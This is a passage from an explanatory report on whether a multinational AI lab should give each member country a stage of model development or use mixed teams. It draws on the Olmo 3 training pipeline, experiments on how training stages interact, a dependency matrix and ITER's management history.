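# Dividing a Multinational AI Lab: A Stage for Each Country or Mixed Teams

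## What it means to divide a joint AI lab between countries

A joint AI lab is an organisation in which several states together fund and govern the development of AI models. The states that take part are its members. Their usual reason for joining is cost. Training a leading model costs the same whether ten million people go on to use it or a billion, so a mid-sized country that trains one alone carries the whole bill for a small market. Running the finished model is another matter, because that cost grows with the number of users and each country can pay for its own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, build much of their case for a joint lab on this difference. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They also project that a single leading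 training run, at about $0.5 billion in 2025, will cost $6.6 billion by 2028. (The research group Epoch AI, which supplied much of the data, warns that the method behind such figures is unreliable, so they are good for orders of magnitude and not much more.)

Once governments agree to fund a joint AI lab together, they have to decide who does the work. They can give each member a national module, which is a whole stage of model development that the member staffs, runs and owns. Or they can build mixed teams, in which people from several or all members work on the same stage and each person sees only what the job requires. The choice largely determines what a government can take with it if it falls out with the others, and what it can shut down. Few joint AI labs exist, so most of the evidence comes from older joint projects in fusion, space, aircraft and wartime nuclear research, some of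 which are better comparisons than others.

### The stages, the weights and the recipe

Model development has five stages:

- Data. Staff gather text, code, images and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and pay experts to label examples or write new ones.
- Pretraining. The model works through that material and adjusts itself to predict what comes next, in a run that can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months.
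- Post-training. Engineers turn the raw predictor into something people can use. They train it on worked examples, on human judgements of its answers and on tasks that a computer can mark.
- Evaluation. Testers measure what the model can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous.
- Computing infrastructure. This means the chips, the buildings, the power supply and the software that keeps thousands of processors working on one job.

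The stages depend on one another, and a fault in one often shows up first somewhere else.

This work produces two different things, the weights and the recipe. The weights are a file of the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The recipe is the data choices, settings, code and methods that a lab needs to train the model again. Some of it is stored in files too, but much of it is in people's memories, such as which settings ruined a run and which data sources weren't worth the trouble.

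A country that leaves with the weights but not the recipe has a working model that becomes more outdated each month, and little idea of how to build the next one. A country that leaves with only the recipe has no model until it finds enough processors and data, but after that it can keep making new ones. The lab can encrypt the weights and keep them on a few guarded machines, but it can't do the same with what its engineers remember of the recipe. Patent law doesn't help much either because, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets. A patent still binds a former partner who has read it, whereas a trade secret loses most of its value once the wrong people know it, and suing a foreign government over what its engineers remember is unlikely to succeed.

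### One fault in two labs

Suppose a joint lab's new model answers badly whenever a question depends on a table of numbers. A cleaning program in the data stage misclassified tables as page clutter and deleted them, but nobody has found this cause yet.

In a lab of national modules, Canada might own data, Japan pretraining and Norway evaluation. The Norwegian testers notice that the model struggles to read tables and tell the Japanese engineers, who search the dataset Canada delivered and find hardly any tables in it. They can't see why, because the interface, the agreed form in which one stage hands its work to another, covers the finished dataset but not the program that cleaned it. Japan sends the report to Canada, where staff find the bad cleaning rule, correct it, clean the material again and deliver a new version. Japan then decides whether to train the model further on the new data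 or go back to an earlier saved copy. The model learns to read tables, but Norway and Japan still don't know how Canada's cleaning program works, and Canada has learned nothing about how Japan set up the training run.

If the same lab has mixed teams, a Norwegian on the evaluation team might file a fault report. A Japanese engineer on the data team reads the cleaning program and traces the fault to one rule, and a Canadian teammate checks her correction. The pretraining team, which also has people from all three countries, then uses the new dataset. The Japanese engineer can read the cleaning program because she works on data, but she can't open the weights or the pretraining settings, even though Japanese colleagues on the pretraining team can. Under this system, called role-based access, a person's job determines which files, code and systems they can see or change, regardless of nationality.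 For an especially sensitive item, such as the exact proportions in which the lab mixes its data sources, the lab can also name a need-to-know group, the only people allowed to know it.

Both labs fixed the fault. What differs is who understands the cleaning program afterwards: one country in the lab of national modules, at least two in the lab of mixed teams. (A lab could also use one design for some stages and the other for the rest.)

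### Four tests

Suppose that Canada then leaves. It might withdraw, or the other members might suspend or expel it, and all of these count as exit.

Leakage on exit is the sensitive knowledge and files that a member still has after it leaves. If Canada leaves the lab of national modules, it keeps full knowledge of the data stage and little about the others. If it leaves the lab of mixed teams, its nationals take home some knowledge of every stage they worked on. How much depends on how strictly the lab enforced its permissions and how senior the Canadians were. It isn't obvious which is worse. A working knowledge of five stages could be worth more to a rival project than deep knowledge of one, but the deep knowledge could be worth more if that stage is where everyone else gets stuck.

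A choke point is a stage or asset that one member can withhold to stop the whole lab. If Canada runs the data stage and leaves, nobody remaining knows how to clean data, and the next model has to wait until someone learns. With a mixed data team, the Japanese and Norwegian engineers could carry on short-handed. Canada can also gain leverage from a choke point without leaving, by making a credible threat to leave during a budget negotiation. Mixed teams help less with hardware than with know-how, because a data centre is located in one country and depends on that country's power grid, regardless of who works there.

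Coordination cost is the time, money and staff that a lab spends on making its parts work together. In the national version, the report about the tables crossed two borders and a corrected dataset came back across one, with separate managers on each side. The mixed version avoids most of the resulting delay, but it requires relocating staff, vetting them to a standard that every member trusts, keeping thousands of permissions up to date and working out whose employment law applies.

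Unequal membership can also cause resentment. Members seldom contribute equal money or talent, so a joint lab may set up membership tiers, which give each class of members different rights to information, posts, votes or results. Even without formal tiers, some members will do better than others. With national modules, a country that receives evaluation may well feel shortchanged if its neighbour receives pretraining. With mixed teams, members quarrel instead over senior posts and over whose nationals sit in the need-to-know groups. On this point, a division can be judged by whether the members that do worse stay in the lab, keep paying and keep sending good people.

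The decision is hard mostly because these tests conflict. Teaching the cleaning program to engineers from three countries removes a choke point, but it also gives two more countries knowledge they can take home. Letting fewer people see the program reduces leakage, but it slows repairs and leaves more colleagues aware that they are excluded.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven governments now face this decision. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital alone and need too much computing power and engineering for a university.

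EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip maker AMD. The participating countries also plan to give the lab 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computing infrastructure. A GPU hour is one AI processor running for one hour, so this equals roughly 11,400 processors running day and night, a little under half of the 24,000 in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, the computing time would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' cash. So much of the states' contribution may be in kind, meaning goods, work or computing time instead of money.

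This is small by the standards of the leading companies. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster of 2026 will cost $5.7 billion before any training. Whether that matters depends on EFAI's purpose, which accounts describe somewhat differently. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents it as a lab for frontier models, meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The Élysée emphasizes long-term research "beyond large language models". The purpose affects how countries can divide the work, because giving each country its own stage requires knowing that stage's inputs and outputs. A lab still looking for a new kind of model may not have a settled sequence of stages to assign.

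Telecompaper reports that EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Before then it needs a legal body, and the founders have chosen a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form through which several member states can run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* reports that eight member states have set up an EDIC to pool resources for shared digital services in education. But teaching software is much less risky to own jointly than an advanced AI model, so EFAI's founders can learn little from this precedent about guarding secrets or surviving a member's departure.

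EFAI's founders speak of a single dedicated lab that pools talent from across Europe, which suggests mixed teams. But the processors will belong to public computing centres, so each country's contribution could resemble a national module, at least for computing infrastructure. The funding, computing time and legal form do not determine where the researchers will work, who will employ them or whether any country will get a stage of its own, so EFAI could still adopt either arrangement.

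EFAI's openness changes how much each test matters. If EFAI publishes its weights, code and methods, a departing member takes little that others lack beyond unfinished work and its people's practical skill. But "open science" can mean much less, such as papers without weights, and openness reduces leakage only for what is actually published. Openness also might not last. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading AI states to oppose the release of open weights once such models approach the thresholds at which developers now restrict their most capable closed models. If EFAI builds such a model, its founders could face the same pressure, and would then have to guard secrets in an organisation they designed to have none.

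Publishing a lab's research does not remove its choke points. If a country that supplied a quarter of EFAI's computing time pulled out, the lab would lose 25 million GPU hours a year, which its published papers could not replace. The lab could lose its private partners' money in a similar way, although companies are not members. It also depends on suppliers outside the lab, as the blueprint acknowledges, because the processors that such a partnership needs come in practice from American companies.

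### What the proposals say about dividing the work

The 29-author blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, comes closest to describing how a joint lab would work inside. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. It recommends a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, because top researchers need a critical mass of colleagues around them. That rules out a site in every member country and favours mixed teams, since researchers from many countries would have to gather in a few places. But the blueprint also recommends using members' "comparative advantages" and letting them contribute computing infrastructure, data or talent as well as cash, with rights to the results in proportion, which favours national modules. Members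 would pool pretraining, while their own companies would be free to concentrate on post-training and applications.

The blueprint warns that a foreign supplier could cut off computing power in a crisis, and it recommends that the partnership use as little foreign computing as possible. It doesn't apply the same reasoning to the partners themselves, although the reasoning seems to apply with nearly equal force, because a friendly government that runs the only pretraining site can also cut the others off. The closest it comes is a remark that members with differing interests would find it hard to agree on withholding a model from the rest of the world. That may be right about a joint decision, but it doesn't address one member acting alone. The blueprint insists that any agreement cover jointly developed industrial secrets, but it includes no terms for withdrawal, doesn't say who would staff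 which stage, and sets no rules for access inside the lab.

Other proposals rely heavily on a precedent. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from many countries share machines that none of those countries could afford alone. CERN is an encouraging model for mixed teams, but it publishes its results, so a joint AI lab with secrets can learn little about leakage from its history.

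The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) uses Intelsat, through which states jointly owned communications satellites from 1964, as the template for an international AI project. Each member's votes depended on its investment, and the United States began with more than half. An American company, Comsat, also managed the system in its early years. Intelsat therefore shows how many countries can share ownership while one of them runs most of the engineering, a third possibility alongside national modules and mixed teams. Under this arrangement, the other members have shares and votes but quite possibly very few people who understand how the system works.

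Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal is for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The comparison here is with the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35 combat aircraft. Partner countries help fund its development and their firms make parts, while an American contractor assembles the aircraft. This is the closest precedent to a division by national module. It depends on aircraft engineers being able to specify a wing part in a drawing closely enough for a factory abroad to make it and for an inspector to reject a bad one. By contrast, the dataset with the missing tables would have passed most inspections, and nobody found the fault until somebody had trained a model on it.

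## Listing the stages and how they depend on each other

Before assigning any stage to a country, a designer should list what goes into each stage, what comes out, which knowledge is sensitive and what the next team must be told. Leading companies publish too little about their methods to fill in such a list. The best source is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built them. Ai2 also released the data, code, training logs and partly trained copies along with the finished models.

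Olmo 3 is small. Its largest version has 32 billion weights, and the final training took 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. A leading training run in 2025 cost nearly 200 times as much. Other developers describe broadly the same steps, so the dependencies between them probably hold at a larger lab too, though the proportions of time and money may differ.

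### What each stage takes in and hands over

For the data stage, Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them, and deleting duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. Staff then added program code, maths pages and about 100 million PDFs, mostly academic. One rule discarded any PDF that was more than 30% tables, so the fault in the imaginary Canadian cleaning program is plausible.

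To choose the proportions, staff trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested each one and calculated which mixture should score best. They did this in three rounds because the sources kept changing and the PDFs were ready much later than the rest. The final mixture has 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and includes the best web pages up to seven times. Anyone can download most of the raw text, so a lab that keeps secrets would mainly guard the filters, the proportions and how often pages are repeated.

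The data mixture also determines what the model is good at. In one trial, Ai2 weighted a later mixture towards maths, code and reasoning. The maths score rose from 57.3 to 60.8, but the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions fell from 77.4 to 69.6. A country that owned the data stage would make this trade-off for all the others.

Pretraining took about 47 days, nearly all of it on the main run. The last few days went to mid-training, a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then to training on long documents so that the model could handle longer texts. Here mid-training counts as part of pretraining, not as one of the five stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that developers order this work differently. Training on long texts came before mid-training for Meta's Llama 3.1, after it for Alibaba's Qwen models, and only once post-training had begun for the Chinese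 model GLM 4.5. If a treaty gave pretraining to one member and post-training to another, it would have to specify which of them does mid-training and long-text training, and the best answer might change with the next model.

Post-training took about nine days and had three steps. The model first imitated about 2.3 million worked examples, then learned from 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and the training software rewarded good answers. For the smaller version of Olmo 3, staff had the model try each problem eight times beforehand and removed those it solved more than five times, so they couldn't settle the problem set until they had the model. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of the large model for another 21 days, and its score on one test of following instructions rose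 from 47.6 to 68.1.

Evaluation scores models from every point in this process. While Ai2 developed its post-training methods, tests used 10–20% of the computing budget. Evaluators also have to make sure that the training data doesn't contain the test questions. Ai2 found complete copies of some test sets in its mid-training data and removed them. Searching for copies requires access to both the data and the questions. With national modules, either the country that owns data sees the tests, and could train the model to pass them, or the country that owns evaluation gets access to the data.

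A lab can treat the buildings and electricity for its computing roughly as a utility, but not the software. During reinforcement learning, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate the large model's answers and eight to train on them, and the eight were still idle 75% of the time, waiting for answers. In a benchmark, changes to the software raised output from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second. The most effective change loaded new weights while the model was partway through its answers. An engineer making that change has to understand the training method as well as the machines.

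Ai2 had no secrets to keep, so the entries on sensitive knowledge below are a judgement about what a competing lab would guard.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Sensitive knowledge | What the next team must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Web pages, PDFs, code; results from small trial models | Tokens in a chosen mixture | Filters, proportions, repeats, sources that failed | What the filters removed, which topics are rare, which formats appear |
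| Pretraining | The mixture, a model design, processor time | Weights of the base model, plus earlier saved copies | The weights, the settings, the causes of failed runs | What the model has seen, how the settings changed during the run, which copies exist |
| Post-training | The base model, worked examples, answer pairs, problems | Weights of the finished model | The weights, the problem sets, the reward rules | Intended uses, answer format, weaknesses noticed in training |
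| Evaluation | Models from every stage, test questions | Scores and fault reports | Unpublished questions, findings about dangerous abilities | Which scores are unreliable, which tests overlap with the training data |
| Computing infrastructure | Chips, power, forecasts of demand | Processor time and training software | The tuned software, the security arrangements | Planned outages, memory limits, how to restart after a crash |

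### How earlier training limits later training

The stages of model development depend on each other more than a list like this shows. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that each team needs more than the finished product of the team before it, especially in reinforcement learning, where results depend on choices that other teams made months earlier.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the cleanest experiment, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained very small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The problems shared the same logic but had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The reinforcement learning always used 200,000 problems, half of them from one particular setting. The researchers varied only how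 often that setting had appeared in pretraining, where it came up in just the simplest problems.

When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach it. At 1% it worked, even for problems that needed 20 operations. A model passed if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right answer and the right steps. The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to large models trained on real text. But if pretraining included too little of the relevant data, a post-training team could spend its whole budget without success because of a decision it had no part in and might not know about.

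Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. The best split was mostly mid-training for problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and mostly reinforcement learning for much harder ones. A research director inside one lab can move computing time between the two stages in an afternoon, but if each stage belonged to a different country, the countries would have to negotiate the change in their budgets.

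Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, gave the same reinforcement learning in maths to two base models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Qwen improved substantially. Llama barely improved, and it tended to state an answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The researchers then trained the Llama base model on another 200 billion tokens, mostly maths web pages, followed by 20 billion that included worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the best version matched Qwen.

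One of their smaller experiments is more worrying for national modules. They saved copies of Llama after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of extra training. The 70-billion and 100-billion copies were about equal on standard tests of the base model, but the 100-billion copy was better after reinforcement learning. The choice of data had a similar effect. Two collections of maths pages led to only slightly different base models, but one brought large gains in reinforcement learning and the other almost none.

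A country that receives a base model from another country would presumably want an acceptance test, as an aircraft maker does for a wing part. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, standard tests would have rated the two copies as equal. The receiving country would have had to run part of its own stage on each copy to tell them apart, then report back. Ai2 did something similar before settling on its final mixture for mid-training. Over five major rounds, it trained a model on each candidate mixture and put each model through a quick trial of post-training. The average score after that trial rose from 35.2 in the first round to 37.3 in the fifth.

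The settings of a training run can matter as much as the data. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that leaving it high makes later training on worked examples more effective. The paper also gives a formula for the general problem, in which a developer chooses the methods for pretraining, mid-training and post-training together to maximise the final model's score. National modules would tend to split that choice, because each country would work on improving its own stage and, unless the agreement prevented it, would be judged by a separate test.

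Earlier stages also depend on later ones. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. To prepare a model for post-training, Ai2 tried including conversations with these markers in mid-training. The model then scattered markers through its answers, which the grading software couldn't read, and its score on a test of school maths fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02, so the model could probably still do the maths. Ai2 decided to save the markers until post-training. The problem is easy to fix once someone sees the cause, but two countries dividing these stages between them would have had to anticipate it when they wrote their agreement.

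All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones a joint lab would want, and two of the papers dealt only with maths. Larger models trained on more varied data might be less sensitive to mismatches between stages. But Ai2 found it worthwhile to keep testing one stage by running the next, and companies with bigger models have more money at stake in each run, so they probably need to do the same.

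### A dependency matrix for the five stages

The design structure matrix is a standard way for engineers to record dependencies like these. It is a square grid with the same items listed down the side and across the top. The University of Maryland's *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* explains that it records what information each activity needs before it can start and where its output goes. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues used such a grid to map the tasks in complex design projects and look for better sequences in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (1993). A joint lab can use one to decide where to divide its work.

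In the matrix below, each row shows what one stage needs from the others. A score of 1 means a finished product or service with a written description is enough. A score of 2 means the teams have to exchange results repeatedly. A score of 3 means the receiving team has to see how the other team works, or do part of that work itself. The scores are rough judgements, based mostly on Olmo 3 and the experiments on reinforcement learning.

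| This stage needs | from data | from pretraining | from post-training | from evaluation | from infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pretraining | 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Post-training | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Computing infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |

Data's dependence on pretraining scores a 3 because Ai2's data staff could only choose a mixture by training models on it, which requires the pretraining software and the model's design. Post-training's dependence on data also scores a 3 because post-training staff have to know what the model has and hasn't been trained on. Evaluation mostly needs a copy of the model and somewhere to run it, so the scores in its row are low.

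Adding the scores in both directions gives a rough estimate of the difficulty each boundary between stages would cause. The highest total is 6, for data with pretraining and for post-training with infrastructure. Post-training totals 5 with data and 5 with pretraining. Evaluation totals 4 with data, because of the search for leaked test questions, 3 with pretraining or post-training, and 2 with infrastructure. Infrastructure totals 4 with pretraining and 2 with data.

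Evaluation is therefore the easiest stage to give to a single country. The scores for its four boundaries add up to 12, compared with 14 for infrastructure and between 17 and 19 for each of the other three stages. Someone else might well score the grid differently, and adding the scores assumes that a 2 is exactly twice a 1, which nobody has measured. But evaluation's ranking is fairly secure, because its total would reach only 14 even if the boundary between evaluation and data were scored 3 in both directions.

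With five national modules, all ten boundaries run between countries, and their scores total 40. Keeping data, pretraining and post-training together removes three of the highest-scoring boundaries and reduces the total to 24. Moving the engineers who write the training software into the teams that use it reduces the total again, to about 18. Infrastructure then covers only chips, buildings and power, which need little more than a written description on either side. Browning's *The Design Structure Matrix* lists, as one benefit of modularity, that engineers can modify a system with minimal disruption. A joint lab could expect that benefit in evaluation and hardware, but little of it in data, pretraining and post-training.

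Some of the easiest places to divide the work are within a single stage. For mid-training, Ai2 tested possible data sources separately. Staff typically mixed 5 billion tokens of a new source with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, trained briefly on the mix and compared the result with training on web text alone. For maths, they considered 25 sources this way, over 80 runs. People working on maths, code and general knowledge could do this side by side, and in principle in different countries, without knowing much about each other's methods. They still needed a central team to combine the sources, since material that improved one ability often damaged another.

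The matrix has a serious limitation because it is based on the assumption that every team wants to cooperate. A data centre can need little coordination with the rest of the lab and still be the place where one team could most easily block the lab's work.

### Five members and 500 staff

To compare the two designs on leakage and outages, suppose Canada, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Sweden form a joint lab. Each country sends 100 technical staff, so the lab employs 500, with 100 in each of the five stages.

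With national modules, Canada staffs data, Japan pretraining, South Korea post-training, Norway evaluation and Sweden computing infrastructure. With mixed teams, each stage has 20 people from each member. Each member has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, independent of the others, so there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the five leaves in the first year. If Canada leaves, a lab with national modules loses all 100 people who work on data and nobody else, while one with mixed teams loses 20 people from every stage.

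These numbers are illustrative. The 3% mainly gives both designs the same risk and isn't estimated from past joint projects. In a real lab, the number of people each member sends and the number each stage needs would vary. The least realistic assumption is probably that members leave independently, since a quarrel bad enough to drive out one member could easily drive out a second.

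## Giving each member a stage of its own

National modules appeal to governments largely for political and legal reasons. A minister who has spent several hundred million euros on a joint lab can show parliament a building, a payroll and a stage of the work that belongs to the country. Staff can work in their own country under its employment law, and data that can't legally leave the country can stay there. The design also limits how many people see the whole project. In the five-member lab, a Canadian data engineer never needs to open Japan's pretraining settings, and perhaps a dozen people in a central office need an overview of all five stages.

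The drawback is that every boundary between stages becomes a boundary between countries, so members need contracts for much of what colleagues in one building could settle by talking. They have to choose which stages to hand out, put a value on each, and agree on interfaces and acceptance tests. They also need a central integrator to make the parts work together, and rules on who owns the results and what a member hands over when it leaves.

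ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has tried nearly all of this on a large scale. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they supply most of the reactor as finished components instead of cash. According to Science (2014), every partner wanted experience that could help it in a future fusion industry, so the founding agreement divided the components among them. Governments that want their own AI industries would probably bargain similarly.

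### Choosing the stages and putting a value on them

Based on the dependency matrix, the lab should probably hand out evaluation first, then chips, buildings and power. It should hand out data, pretraining and post-training only if members insist, as they will if there are five of them and each wants a stage. The lab also has to consider what each country is good at. ITER's members divided the work by industrial capacity and by share of the cost, with the EU covering 45.5% of the cost and the other six just over 9% each. Those two criteria can easily conflict, since the country best at a job may already have used up its share.

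Stages also differ in cost, so a lab needs a common unit for comparing them. ITER's system starts with a contract called a procurement arrangement. In June 2015, three months after becoming ITER's director-general, Bigot described the process in *Pull together for fusion*. For each package of work, the central ITER Organization signs an arrangement with the member's domestic agency, the office that buys components on that member's behalf. The arrangement contains all the technical specifications and management requirements. The agency then invites bids and chooses a company to make the part.

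The company usually delivers straight to the ITER Organization, which decides whether to accept the part. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), published by Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency, explains how the agency then gets credit for the part. Each arrangement has a fixed value, spread over milestones. Once the ITER Organization has verified a milestone, it releases that milestone's credit, whatever the work cost. The credits are in "ITER units of account", which Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) calls a virtual currency.

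A joint AI lab could copy this. In the hypothetical example below, five equal members owe 200 credits each, and computing infrastructure takes half the total because processors are the largest expense.

| Member | Stage | Value of the stage | Share owed | Settled in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Data | 150 | 200 | Pays 50 |
| Japan | Pretraining | 120 | 200 | Pays 80 |
| South Korea | Post-training | 150 | 200 | Pays 50 |
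| Norway | Evaluation | 80 | 200 | Pays 120 |
| Sweden | Computing infrastructure | 500 | 200 | Receives 300 |

Norway has the stage that is easiest to separate, but more than half of its contribution is a payment to Sweden, which gives Norway no visible national return. Norwegian negotiators would therefore push for evaluation to be valued more highly, and they would have a reasonable case, because good safety tests and well-filtered datasets have no published market price.

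Fixed credits protect the other members from inflated bills. If Canada's data work costs twice as much as planned, Canada pays the difference. But Canada then has an incentive to reach the milestone as cheaply as possible and do nothing further, so the tests that release the credits must check everything the lab needs from the work. The credit values would also go out of date faster than ITER's, because the best division of computing between pretraining and post-training can change from one model to the next, while a reactor's list of parts changes slowly. The lab would therefore have to renegotiate the values for each generation.

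### Interfaces and acceptance tests

ITER's most instructive problem was with its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction. The vessel's nine wedge-shaped sectors are each more than 14 metres high and weigh 440 tonnes, and they have to match to within a few millimetres. The members originally assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea, and the ITER Organization was to join the sectors.

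Bigot said that, as a result, the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerance margins. Each had to prove its methods separately, including by building mock-ups, which added to the cost. Any modification affected other components and led to long exchanges between the ITER Organization, the agencies and their suppliers. By 2015 this had cost tens of millions of euros, and Bigot thought it was too late to reverse the split.

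The members did adjust it a year later. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), a 2016 agreement moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea, which delivered the last of its four in November 2024. Europe's fifth and last sector arrived in October 2026, about 16 years after work on Europe's sectors began. So a lab can reassign part of a national module when one member falls behind, as long as another member already knows how to do the work.

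Late parts could also cause trouble. One of ITER's largest buildings, meant for making ring-shaped magnets up to 24 metres across, was finished in December 2011 but stood inactive for years because the contracts for its tools were late. Work on the reactor's foundations stopped in June 2013 after disputes over the design and didn't resume for eight months.

An AI lab has an advantage here because its members can correct a dataset in days or weeks and send it anywhere at almost no cost. But nobody can measure a dataset with a gauge, so the interface has to cover the background that the next team needs as well as the product itself. An acceptance test should include a short trial of the next stage, like the ones Ai2 ran on its mid-training mixtures. Neither the member that made the product nor the member that will blame it for later failures should run this trial. At ITER, the central organisation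 decides whether to accept a product. An AI integrator that did the same would need its own processors and its own small post-training team.

Some faults, like the deleted tables, will still get through, and the contract should specify who pays when one appears four months later. A reasonable rule is that the supplying member repairs its own mistakes for a fixed period, while the lab pays for changes that the integrator requests. ITER was late to adopt a rule similar to the second part. A central reserve fund now pays the European agency for changes that the ITER Organization has requested since March 2015. Bigot wrote that before then, problems led to bickering over who should pay.

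### An integrator with authority over the members

In ITER's first years, its integrator, the ITER Organization, had large responsibilities but little power. It validated the design, answered for safety, coordinated manufacturing, checked quality and was to assemble and run the machine. But the domestic agencies were legally and administratively independent of it, and they held the contracts with industry. Science reported that when an agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes went behind their backs to pressure them through its government's delegates to the ITER Council, the project's governing body, which acted only on unanimous decisions.

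National interests also shaped the central organisation. Deputy directors-general from the members each ran a large department while officially representing their home governments. When such a deputy has to choose between two suppliers, the department's interests may favour one and the home government's the other. The nationalities of senior managers, and of the staff as a whole, had to reflect the division of funding.

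The ITER agreement requires a management assessment every two years, and the third, in 2013, was scathing. The council restricted the full report to a few people, but the summary leaked. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names the reviewers as William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and two other Americans. They called the project's leadership weak and warned, in words quoted by Physics Today, that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, they also found that the centre and the agencies worked largely independently and didn't see that the project's success depended on their working together. Their 11 recommendations included a quicker change of director-general, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule.

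The division between countries doesn't explain all of this. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes another passage of the summary, which criticised an academic culture of long debates in which "key decisions lacked ownership". Many research organisations that don't involve seven governments have the same problem. Some of the criticism fell on the director-general, Osamu Motojima, although the council's chair told *Science* that some of the obstacles were outside his control. Motojima (2013) had already asked the council for more authority and for central management of construction.

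The council approved reforms in February 2014, and Bigot took the job a year later on condition that he have full authority over the project. Heads of the agencies and the central departments began meeting at least monthly on a board that could settle disputes. Project teams of 20 to 50 people, drawn from the centre and the agencies by skill and experience, took over technical problems, and the centre and the agencies started to lend each other staff. ITER addressed the problems with its national modules partly by putting mixed teams at the boundaries between them.

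The results since then are encouraging, but they are only moderate evidence that the reforms worked. Fusion for Energy completed 91% of the milestones due in 2025, its best year so far. Workers installed the sixth of the nine vessel modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in late November 2026 and that the last two are due by mid-2027. However, the sixth module was early relative to a 2024 plan that had just added ten years to the assembly phase.

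An AI lab would be wise to give its integrator the power, from the start, to reject a delivery, order a change, form a joint team, and move computing time between stages without a vote. The integrator also needs a reserve of money. Bigot's experience of industrial projects suggested about 20% of fabrication costs. In the invented lab with 1,000 credits, that proportion would be 200 credits, as much as a member's whole contribution.

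Members won't like this, and the usual European research contract would let them avoid it. MWGaiaDN (2022), the consortium agreement for an astronomy project, follows a standard model called DESCA. Its coordinator collects reports and passes on money, but may not bind the partners or enlarge its own role. A partner may veto any decision that it can show would severely affect its work, costs or intellectual property. That works for astronomers who share telescope data, but in an AI lab, Japan could use the same clause to block a transfer of computing time from pretraining to post-training.

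A strong integrator weakens one of the arguments for national modules. Its staff must understand every stage well enough to reject bad work, so they become the few people who see everything, and governments will compete to place their nationals among them.

### What ITER has cost

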